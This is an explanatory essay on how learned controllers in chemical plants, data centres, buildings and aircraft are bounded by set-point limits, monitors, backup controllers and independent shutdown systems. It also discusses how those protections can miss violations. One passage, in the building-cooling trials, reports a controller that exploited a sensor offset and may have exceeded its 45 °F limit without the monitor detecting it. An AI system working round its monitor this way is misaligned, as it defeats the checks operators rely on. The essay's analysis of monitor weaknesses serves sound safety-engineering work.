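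## Limits on automated set-points in industrial plants

An industrial plant may hold tonnes of hot, reacting material, which can't be stopped by braking as a vehicle can. A learned controller usually sends set-points, which are target values for quantities such as temperature, flow and pressure. An ordinary control system then moves the valves and pumps to reach them. Limits on the set-points form the output envelope. Operator alarms, an automatic shutdown system and physical relief devices back up these limits.

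### One rising temperature

In an imaginary chemical reactor, a reaction in a tank of liquid releases heat, and cooling water carries the heat away. A learned optimiser requests a set-point of 156 °C because the reaction would go faster at that temperature. The highest permitted set-point is 150 °C, so the monitor clamps the request to 150 °C and the control system holds the reactor there.

Then the cooling valve sticks partly closed. The set-point is still in range, so the first layer has nothing to refuse. Suppose the reaction would warm the liquid by 2 °C per minute at 150 °C, and twice as fast for every 10 °C above that, while the remaining cooling takes away only 1 °C per minute. Ignoring the material that the reaction uses up, and assuming that each layer fails in turn, the temperature passes the thresholds at these times:

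| Layer | Threshold | Time since the valve stuck | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-point limit | Requests above 150 °C | None | No effect on this fault |
| Ordinary control system | Any rise above the set-point | Almost at once | Orders the valve to open, but it does not move |
| Operator alarm | 160 °C | 5 min 50 s | Operators should cut the feed |
| Shutdown system | 175 °C | 8 min 40 s | Trip: stops the feed and starts emergency cooling |
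| Relief device | The pressure reached at about 190 °C | 9 min 30 s | Vents the tank into a containment vessel |

Operators have less than three minutes while the temperature rises the 15 °C from the alarm to the trip, and an alarm flood could use up most of that time. The next 15 °C rise takes less than one minute. An alarm at 155 °C would give the operators five minutes, but ordinary fluctuations would set it off more often.

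The relief device may be a spring-loaded valve or a disc that bursts at a set pressure. It needs no electricity or software, so a faulty program cannot hold it shut. It acts last because it releases the tank's hot contents, which must have somewhere safe to go.

### Why the shutdown system is separate

If the shutdown system shared a temperature probe with the control system and the probe stuck at 150 °C, neither system would respond when the actual temperature rose above that. Engineers therefore give the shutdown system its own sensors, processor and valves. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of plant control systems, describes its main control product as working alongside separate safety systems, emergency shut-off devices and fire protection.

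Retraining the optimiser leaves a separate shutdown system unchanged, but it can affect how often the plant needs a trip. Suppose the shutdown system fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the reactor needs a trip once in ten years, an unprotected overheating happens about once in 10,000 years. If a new optimiser runs the reactor so aggressively that it needs a trip every month, that becomes about once in 83 years. More frequent trips are therefore a reason to narrow the set-point limits, even if every trip works.

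### Safety limits and trip settings in nuclear rules

US law distinguishes between the limit that a nuclear reactor must not exceed and the setting at which its protection acts. *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines safety limits as those that protect the physical barriers against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one, its operator must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), investigate the cause and get the NRC's authorisation before restarting.

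A "limiting safety system setting" is the threshold at which an automatic protective device should act. The operator must choose it so that the device corrects the problem before the reactor reaches the safety limit. If the reactor exceeds that limit, the device acted too late or not at all.

In an NRC example, a safety analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, which then becomes the limit in the plant's licence. The trip setting has to be lower to leave a margin for instrument error and overshoot.

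The same rule also covers equipment condition. "Limiting conditions for operation" are the lowest levels of equipment performance that safe operation requires. If a required emergency pump fails, for example, the operator must shut the reactor down or follow an approved remedy, even if every temperature and pressure is normal. An envelope for a learned controller could similarly withdraw the controller's authority whenever part of the shutdown system is out of service.

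### When shutdown is the wrong response

For plants that reprocess nuclear fuel, § 50.36 requires an operator who exceeds a safety limit to take the specified corrective action or shut down the affected process, unless doing so would reduce the safety margin further. Another eCFR rule makes a similar exception where a shutdown would increase the risk to the public or plant personnel.

Operators cannot quickly make every process safe by switching everything off. The liquid in the imaginary reactor would keep reacting after the feed stopped, so a shutdown that also cut power to the cooling pumps would make the liquid hotter. A nuclear reactor needs cooling after shutdown because radioactive decay continues to produce heat. If a glass furnace cools too far, the molten glass can solidify and damage the lining.

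Restarting has its own hazards. Operators often control the plant by hand as it passes through temperatures and flows it rarely reaches. They may also have to bypass some protections temporarily, because those protections can't distinguish a pump that has not started from one that has failed. A learned controller trained on steady operation has little training data from these conditions.

False trips also waste product. Suppose an optimiser saves $1,000 a day in energy, and each false trip costs $200,000 in spoiled material and idle time. Two extra false trips a year would cost more than the optimiser saves. Where there is time, a designer can put milder responses before the trip, such as rejecting the learned set-points, returning to the ordinary rules or reducing the feed. The best-documented learned controllers in this field rely on these milder responses.

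### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016 DeepMind and Google developed a system that recommended ways to cool Google's data centres with less energy. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), managers decided whether to act on each recommendation, and the system cut cooling energy by around 40%. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and in 2018 the companies announced that the system was controlling the equipment directly.

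*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes. The data centre sends readings from thousands of sensors to the cloud, where neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence and any that break limits written by the operators. It sends the most efficient remaining actions back to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out. This second check can block a command caused by a fault or an intruder in the cloud system, but only if the command breaks a local limit.

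Operators can end AI control at any time, and it also ends automatically if the system violates a safety limit. Control then passes gradually to the ordinary on-site rules, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. The cooling has to keep running during this fallback because the servers would overheat without it.

#### The measured savings

Gamble and Gao report that the improvement over the data centres' historical performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Their measure, the power needed per unit of cooling, accounts for changes in the amount of cooling but not fully for weather or equipment repairs. They attribute the growth to additional training data, but the published graph does not show how much of it came from other changes.

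They also kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety and reliability. The drop from 40% to 30% does not measure the savings lost through this choice, since the two figures may have different baselines.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

DeepMind and Google later tested a similar method with Trane, which supplies building-management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the method's limits in much more detail. The learned controller chose settings for chiller plants, which produce cold water for air conditioning, at a university campus and at a site with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

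The controller had 12 settings. At one site, for example, it could set each chiller's water temperature between 40 and 52 °F (4 and 11 °C) and run one to three cooling towers. There were 59 limits on the settings and another 24 on measured results, such as the temperature of the water reaching the building. Every five minutes, the system repeated these steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all 59 limits on settings.
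2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 measured results for each combination over the next 15 minutes.
3. The system added a safety margin to each average prediction, equal to the standard deviation of the ten predictions. It discarded the combination if any result then broke a limit.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement among the networks. One time in 20, it tried a promising but less certain combination in order to learn from it.
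5. The building's management system ran its own safety checks and could change the settings before passing them to the equipment.

Suppose the water reaching the building must stay at or below 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.2 °F. Adding a standard deviation of 0.5 gives 44.7 °F, so the combination passes, but a standard deviation of 1 would bring the total to 45.2 °F and the combination would fail.

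The system could guarantee the limits on settings but not those on measured results, which also depended on the weather and the networks' accuracy. If all ten networks agreed on a wrong prediction, the margin would be too small. The learned controller kept within the limits on measured results about as often as the ordinary controller. Both broke some of these limits, partly because people had set them too tightly.

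The networks did not predict far enough ahead to decide whether to stop a chiller. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the system first had to determine whether the others could provide enough cooling for that long. Luo and colleagues used written rules for this decision instead.

#### When the limits conflicted

In some cycles, no combination satisfied every limit. The building managers had never had to write their limits as exact inequalities before, and some of the limits conflicted. At other times, the ordinary controller took useful actions that the limits prohibited the learned controller from taking. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to find and relax the unnecessary limits.

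If no combination remained, or if the controller broke a limit by too much, control reverted to the ordinary rules. Either company could also disable the learned controller by hand. An operator then had to flip a switch to restore it. This latched design suits a building well because the cooling can run indefinitely on the ordinary rules at a slightly higher cost.

The controller also learned to work around a sensor error. One chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main sensor, which was used to check the 45 °F limit, so the controller set the chiller to 47 °F to make the main sensor read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is correct if the main sensor was accurate. But if the chiller's sensor was the accurate one, the controller had learned to exceed the limit by 2 °F without the monitor detecting it.

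#### How strong the evidence is

In three-month tests, the savings were 9% at the university and 13% at the other site. The learned and ordinary controllers ran on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling, leaving out the two hours after each handover. This is a fairer comparison than the historical one for the data centres, and the savings were smaller. Trane had also tuned the ordinary controller beforehand, which made it harder to improve on.

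The savings were lower in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment was close to full capacity and the controller had fewer choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the trials as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Without a public primary source, it does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues call its algorithm similar to theirs. Whether the system is labelled reinforcement learning makes little difference to the protection, because trained networks helped choose the commands in both cases.

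### Yokogawa's distillation column

The building controller could learn by trying uncertain settings because a mistake would probably cause only discomfort or wasted energy. Experiments are riskier in a chemical plant. In early 2022, Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR used reinforcement learning to control a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, at a JSR plant in Japan. The test ran continuously for 35 days.

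The column separated two substances with similar boiling points. The controller had to keep the liquid at a suitable level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Experienced operators had previously set the valves by hand because conventional automation could not cope with sudden changes in the weather. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the learned controller adjusted two valves directly instead of sending set-points to a conventional controller, which left one fewer layer between the network and the process.

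The controller learned in a simulator rather than on the plant. Engineers then checked its behaviour against past operating data, including periods with problems. They also ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. They connected it to the plant's control system only after these checks. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block unsafe actions or sequences, and its emergency shut-off and fire-protection systems. The companies also planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

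Yokogawa reports that all products met the required standards and that the controller needed monitoring but essentially no intervention. Even 840 hours without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about one every 280 hours. The published account does not include how often the interlocks acted, so it is hard to tell how much of the safety came from the controller rather than the layers behind it.

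#### Later use

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year in total. In March 2023 ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, formally adopted the controller. Yokogawa (2023) reported that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than with manual control, and that there were no problems as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C.

The company cites the controller's continued use after plant modifications as evidence of its robustness, and says the same model could remain in use. Yet its other account describes a new, more stable version that began operating in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but if they refer to the same one, the evidence for robustness is weaker.

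In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learned controllers jointly run a unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. Yokogawa introduced them in three phases, again after training in a simulator, and kept the plant's existing safety functions. In initial results, the unit used 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. Aramco and Yokogawa were still evaluating the installation when it was announced. All these figures come from companies with an interest in the technology's success, and none comes from a controlled comparison like the building trials.

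### Government guidance for AI in plants

In December 2025 nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here after the US cybersecurity agency that led it. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary. Its main requests of plant owners are to:

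- limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved in the decisions;
- define safe operating bounds, and thresholds for returning to a system without AI;
- make sure that ordinary automation or manual control can take over;
- test AI away from the live plant first, and record its inputs and outputs;
- compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, because they are unreliable and can invent information.

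The first request is hard to reconcile with the systems described above. A controller with a five-minute cycle makes 288 decisions a day, and Google's operators had already found approving and carrying out recommendations too laborious. It is more practical for people to set the bounds, approve any changes to them and decide when to restore the controller after a fault. People then have little chance to stop a bad command that falls within the bounds, so the independent shutdown system has to protect the plant when they miss one.

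Cloud control also conflicts with CISA's preference for designs that send data out of the plant without giving an outside system lasting access to it. Google's design sends commands back to the plant every five minutes. An optimiser on the plant's own computers would avoid that connection, but the owner would have to maintain the optimiser on site.

The guidance also warns that operators may lose the manual skills they need when AI fails. This especially concerns the distillation column, because conventional automation could not run it. ENEOS Materials said it adopted AI partly because experienced staff were retiring. If nobody at the plant can still set the valves by hand, the only remaining fallback may be a shutdown.

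#### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have mostly studied uses of AI other than reactor control. In May 2026, the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, published the findings of a seven-month project with industry on computer vision and data classification (ONR, 2026). An international project at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency looked at real-time monitoring, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). ONR's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) describes the technology's current maturity as low.

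Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* describes earlier guidance from the UK, US and Canadian regulators on managing an AI system according to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. By those criteria, a program that sorts inspection photographs needs much less protection than one that changes a reactor's set-points. UK rules do not prohibit either use. ONR applies the same principles to AI as to any other technology, so a plant operator would have to justify the safety of a learned controller in the same way as for conventional equipment.

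## Showing that an envelope is good enough

A manufacturer could try to justify a learned controller simply by testing it for long enough. For an aircraft, the time required is out of reach. A failure that could destroy the turboprop has to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of flying $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To support the claim at 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that a controller failing exactly once in a billion hours would have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

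$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; T \ge \dfrac{\ln 20}{10^{-9}} \approx 3 \times 10^9$ hours

A thousand turboprops, each flying 2,000 hours a year, would take 1,500 years to complete the test. A single failure would raise the required flight time to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network would restart the count, because a different controller flew the earlier hours.

Simulation is faster. A thousand computers, each running at 100 times real speed, could simulate three billion hours of flight in about three and a half years. However, the result would apply only to the simulated aircraft. If the simulator left out a kind of icing that causes a failure once in a million hours, the test would not reveal that failure.

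### What moves to the monitor and what stays

With a monitor and a backup controller in place, the accident rate is roughly:

$\text{accidents per hour} \approx r\,p + s$

Here $r$ is the hourly rate at which the controller sends commands that would cause an accident, $p$ is the probability that the protection fails to stop such a command, and $s$ is the hourly rate at which the protection itself causes accidents.

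Suppose 3,000 hours without an unsafe command support an $r$ of at most one in 1,000. The protection may then fail no more than about once in a million unsafe commands. By the same arithmetic as before, engineers need three million successful trials to support that figure. If each trial simulates 20 seconds of flight in real time, 100 computers can finish in a week.

The trials support $p$ only for the kinds of unsafe command they include. They provide little evidence about $s$, which has to be well below one in a billion and is therefore as hard to test as the original controller. The manufacturer has to establish $s$ from the design, using written requirements, reviewed code and proofs, which are practical because a monitor is small.

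The manufacturer still has to show that $r$ is low. Nagarajan and colleagues note that evidence from the controller's own development can earn partial credit, so engineers need not treat the controller as a complete black box. The manufacturer also has to show that the controller does its job. For a danger that no limit covers, such as a thunderstorm, $p$ is 1, and safety depends entirely on the controller.

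### Comparing two monitors

Five measures describe most of what a monitor does:

- A missed violation is a breach of a limit that the protection should have prevented.
- A nuisance activation is an intervention when the controller's own command would have been safe.
- The size of the correction is the difference between the command requested and the command sent. Hobbs and colleagues also mention adding up this difference over time, which counts long corrections more heavily than brief ones.
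- Time in backup is how long the protection, and not the primary controller, determines the command.
- The size of the safe set is the share of relevant conditions in which the monitor lets the machine operate.

Two monitors for the turboprop's ceiling show how these measures conflict. The early monitor limits the climb rate to the remaining distance multiplied by 0.064 per second, so in a climb at 3,000 feet per minute it begins to act about 780 feet below the ceiling. The late monitor uses the stopping rule with a level-off at 0.1 g, and in the same climb it begins to act 388 feet below the ceiling. The table compares them in a full-rate climb towards the ceiling with an unexpected half-second delay, and in an ordinary climb to 24,800 feet.

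| Measure | Early monitor | Late monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed violation, with the delay | None | Passes the ceiling by about 25 ft |
| Nuisance activation, ordinary climb | Yes | No |
| Largest correction, ordinary climb | About 740 ft/min | None |
| Time in control, ordinary climb | About 19 s | None |
| Safe set, within 1,000 ft of the ceiling and up to 3,000 ft/min | 61% of conditions | 87% of conditions |

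With a half-second allowance, the late monitor no longer lets the aircraft pass the ceiling, and it still does not interrupt the ordinary climb. Its safe set shrinks only to 86%. The early monitor's one remaining advantage is that it could absorb a delay of a few seconds, so the choice depends on how long the real delays can be, which engineers have to measure.

### Injecting faults

Engineers can find such weaknesses by deliberately causing faults in a simulator or on a test rig. According to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, certification already covers how conventional software handles invalid inputs, degraded sensor data and equipment failures.

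Injected commands should include out-of-range values, jumps, repeats of an old command, missing messages and rapid reversals. The most useful are often in range, such as a full-rate climb close to the ceiling. Sensor tests can make a reading stick, drift or spike, or give two sensors the same false value.

In the 2017 edition of ASTM's run-time assurance standard, the total delay is the time to process the measurements, plus the time to decide, plus the time for the backup to begin acting. If these take 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 seconds in the turboprop, the aircraft climbs another 25 feet before it starts to level off. Testers can then lengthen the delay until the aircraft breaches the ceiling, to measure the actual margin.

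To judge a test, engineers can run it twice from the same starting point, once with the monitor and once without:

| Without the monitor | With the monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | No breach | Correct intervention |
| Breach | Breach | Missed violation |
| No breach | No breach, but a changed command | Nuisance activation |
| No breach | Breach | Harm caused by the protection |

The test record needs the commands and measurements that an airline would record in service, plus the aircraft's true condition, the injected fault and its timing, the margin the monitor calculated, the smallest true margin, and the software versions. The smallest true margin shows the size of a missed violation, and a 5-foot breach needs a different repair from a 500-foot one.

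The number of fault combinations to test grows quickly. With 30 possible faults, there are 435 pairs. Testing each pair at ten points in a flight takes 4,350 runs, or about nine days at three minutes each. Testing every group of three faults the same way would take about 85 days.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, is a NASA study of a drone that taxies by camera. Each simulated run took about three minutes. Their software builds a statistical model from completed runs and uses it to choose the next one, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. This finds weaknesses with fewer runs. Because the software picks difficult conditions on purpose, the share of runs that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in service.

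### NASA's proof of the Simplex design

Tests can cover only some of the possible cases, while a proof covers every case in its model. In 2024 a NASA team verified the Simplex design with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, applies the result to three drone examples.

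The proof uses three statements. $S$ means that the machine is within its limits, $M$ is the monitor's condition for leaving the primary controller in charge, and $G$ is a condition from which the backup can safely take over. The monitor checks $M$ at least once every $\tau$ seconds. The machine always satisfies $S$ if an engineer can prove that:

1. at the start, $S$ is true, and so is either $M$ or $G$;
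2. from any safe condition, the machine stays safe under the monitored primary controller, and whenever $M$ is false, $G$ is true;
3. from any condition that satisfies $G$, the backup keeps $S$ true for as long as it runs.

The primary controller can be a black box, because the second step needs only a bound on what the machine can do between checks. For example, suppose a fixed-wing drone has to stay inside a circular airspace. An untrusted controller flies it in an inner circle, and the backup turns it back towards the centre when it enters the surrounding ring. The ring has to be $\tau v + 2R$ wide, where $\tau$ is the time between checks, $v$ is the drone's top speed and $R$ is its largest turning radius. A drone with a top speed of 50 metres per second, a largest turning radius of 300 metres and a monitor that checks twice a second needs a ring 625 metres wide.

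The proof also limits $\tau$, the time between checks. In one example, a drone follows another and brakes if it gets too close. If both fly at between 10 and 20 metres per second and the follower brakes at 2 m/s², the proof requires a check at least every five seconds.

#### What the proof leaves to the engineer

The same example shows why engineers need to check the step from a proof to a working monitor. With $\Delta V$ for the range of speeds, $A$ for the braking rate and $D$ for the minimum separation, the paper prints the switching distance as:

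$D + \Delta V\,t - \dfrac{A t^2}{2}, \qquad t = \tau + \dfrac{\Delta V}{A}$

With a check every second, the printed formula gives 24 metres more than $D$. But a follower flying 10 metres per second faster than its leader closes 10 metres before the next check and another 25 while braking, or 35 in all. The formula appears to assume that the follower starts braking before the monitor reacts. The mistake may be only in the paper and not in the files that the theorem prover checked, which NASA publishes. An engineer who copied the printed formula would still build a monitor that switches 11 metres too late.

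Slagel and colleagues say they do not address the many difficulties of deploying run-time assurance in an industrial system. The engineer still has to show that the backup behaves as modelled, the measurements are accurate, the monitor runs on time and the code matches the proof. The examples use only one or two dimensions, and the equations for the circular airspace leave out wind. For designs that return control to the primary controller, they prove that the system stays safe through each switch between controllers. A separate, weaker result shows only that some possible run regains the monitor's condition, not that every run does.

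### What ASTM F3269 requires

ASTM F3269 is an architecture standard, and ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. ASTM says a designer complies by deriving requirements for the monitor, backup and other protective parts from the standard, writing them into the specification of the larger system, and then verifying and validating them there. A separate safety assessment determines how rigorous the evidence for each part must be.

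The standard distinguishes "predefined bounds", which the aircraft must not cross, from the thresholds at which the monitor acts. Any breach of a bound counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system, whatever the learned controller did. For the turboprop, the bound would be 25,000 feet, and the threshold in a full-rate climb would be 413 feet lower, allowing for the half-second delay.

The designer also has to show that the safeguards cover every condition in which the controller may operate. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that each condition needs both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If the turboprop's backup did not work below 500 feet, the manufacturer would have to develop another one or bar the learned controller from flying below that height. The backup may perform less well than the controller, as long as it is safe throughout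 the controller's permitted range.

When several monitors recommend different recoveries, the designer must set clear priorities so that the switch receives a single instruction. The standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software, which the manufacturer must handle separately. The standard also aims to let manufacturers upgrade the learned controller after certification with few changes to the approval.

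### Regulators and standards in 2026

Aviation authorities have not adopted run-time assurance as a general route to approving learned controllers. They assign software and equipment to levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, contains the most detailed comparison of US and European practice.

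They describe the FAA's approach as "applications-first". The agency settles new questions with each applicant and plans to write broader standards later. Its first approvals will cover networks that stop learning before they enter service. In an early case, the FAA agreed with Collins on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, so the case is a weak precedent for a network that moves the controls. The FAA's web page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*, last updated on 28 September 2026, listed no drafts.

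The FAA has also paid for research on a much harder case. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes how a manufacturer might argue that a level A network is safe. The report offers a method, not an approval, and covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers.

EASA is writing general guidance first. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will initially accept only networks trained in advance by supervised learning, and none at levels A or B. A manufacturer also can't claim a lower level for a network just because it is part of a larger system. ASTM lets an assured monitor replace evidence about the controller, whereas EASA's guidance treats such protection as an addition to that evidence.

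EASA's formal rules on AI are still proposals. In November 2025 it published detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover systems that assist people or work with them, according to Unmanned Airspace. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. That proposal was not among the recent work EASA (2026) listed for a September conference.

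Separate draft guidance, which was open for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). A turboprop controller trained by reinforcement learning therefore has draft European guidance to follow, but no finished rules.

The main industry standard for developing airborne machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, aimed to publish it in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. A companion report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

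Outside aviation, IEC 61508 is the general functional-safety standard for electronic systems. ISO 26262 adapts its approach to road vehicles, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard listed IEC 61508 and aviation's software standard as conventional methods that are too hard to apply to complex functions. Both require evidence that a network's weights do not readily provide, such as traceable requirements and proof that the software has no unintended functions. Engineers can produce it more easily for openpilot's firmware checks or a reactor's shutdown system, which follow written rules.

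### Whether a verified monitor is enough

The architecture that Collins Aerospace described in 2020 depends on the claim that a verified monitor makes an unverified controller acceptable. NASA's proof supports that claim for any controller that meets the proof's assumptions.

The objection is that the protection may have to act too often. An aggressive optimiser creates the same problem for a reactor's shutdown system. If the protection fails once in a million unsafe commands, a controller that sends ten an hour causes an accident every 100,000 hours on average. ASTM's 2017 edition similarly warned that repeated use of the backup in one mission may be a sign that the complex function is not working properly.

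Supporters can reply that $p$ is the wrong measure for a monitor that works continuously. If the monitor and backup together fail less than once in a billion hours, and every accident requires such a failure, then accidents also happen less than once in a billion hours, however often the controller is wrong. This is a good reason to build the protection to the same level as the function it protects.

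The reply succeeds only if "failure" includes every false assumption, such as a gust stronger than the model allows or ice that weakens the aircraft's response. False assumptions occur much more often than once in a billion hours, and they matter most when the controller operates at the edge of its envelope. With a verified monitor, the manufacturer can therefore provide much less evidence about the controller, but still has to show that the controller rarely needs the monitor.

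Monitoring in service can help maintain that evidence. The turboprop's monitor could lock out the learned controller after a second genuine intervention in one flight, and the airline could withdraw a software version if interventions across its fleet exceeded the rate the manufacturer assumed for approval. The aircraft could also try a second network before the basic fallback, as in He and Schumann's design. Their two networks had different weaknesses, so one could sometimes replace the other. But networks trained on the same data may also share weaknesses, so the aircraft would still need the fallback.
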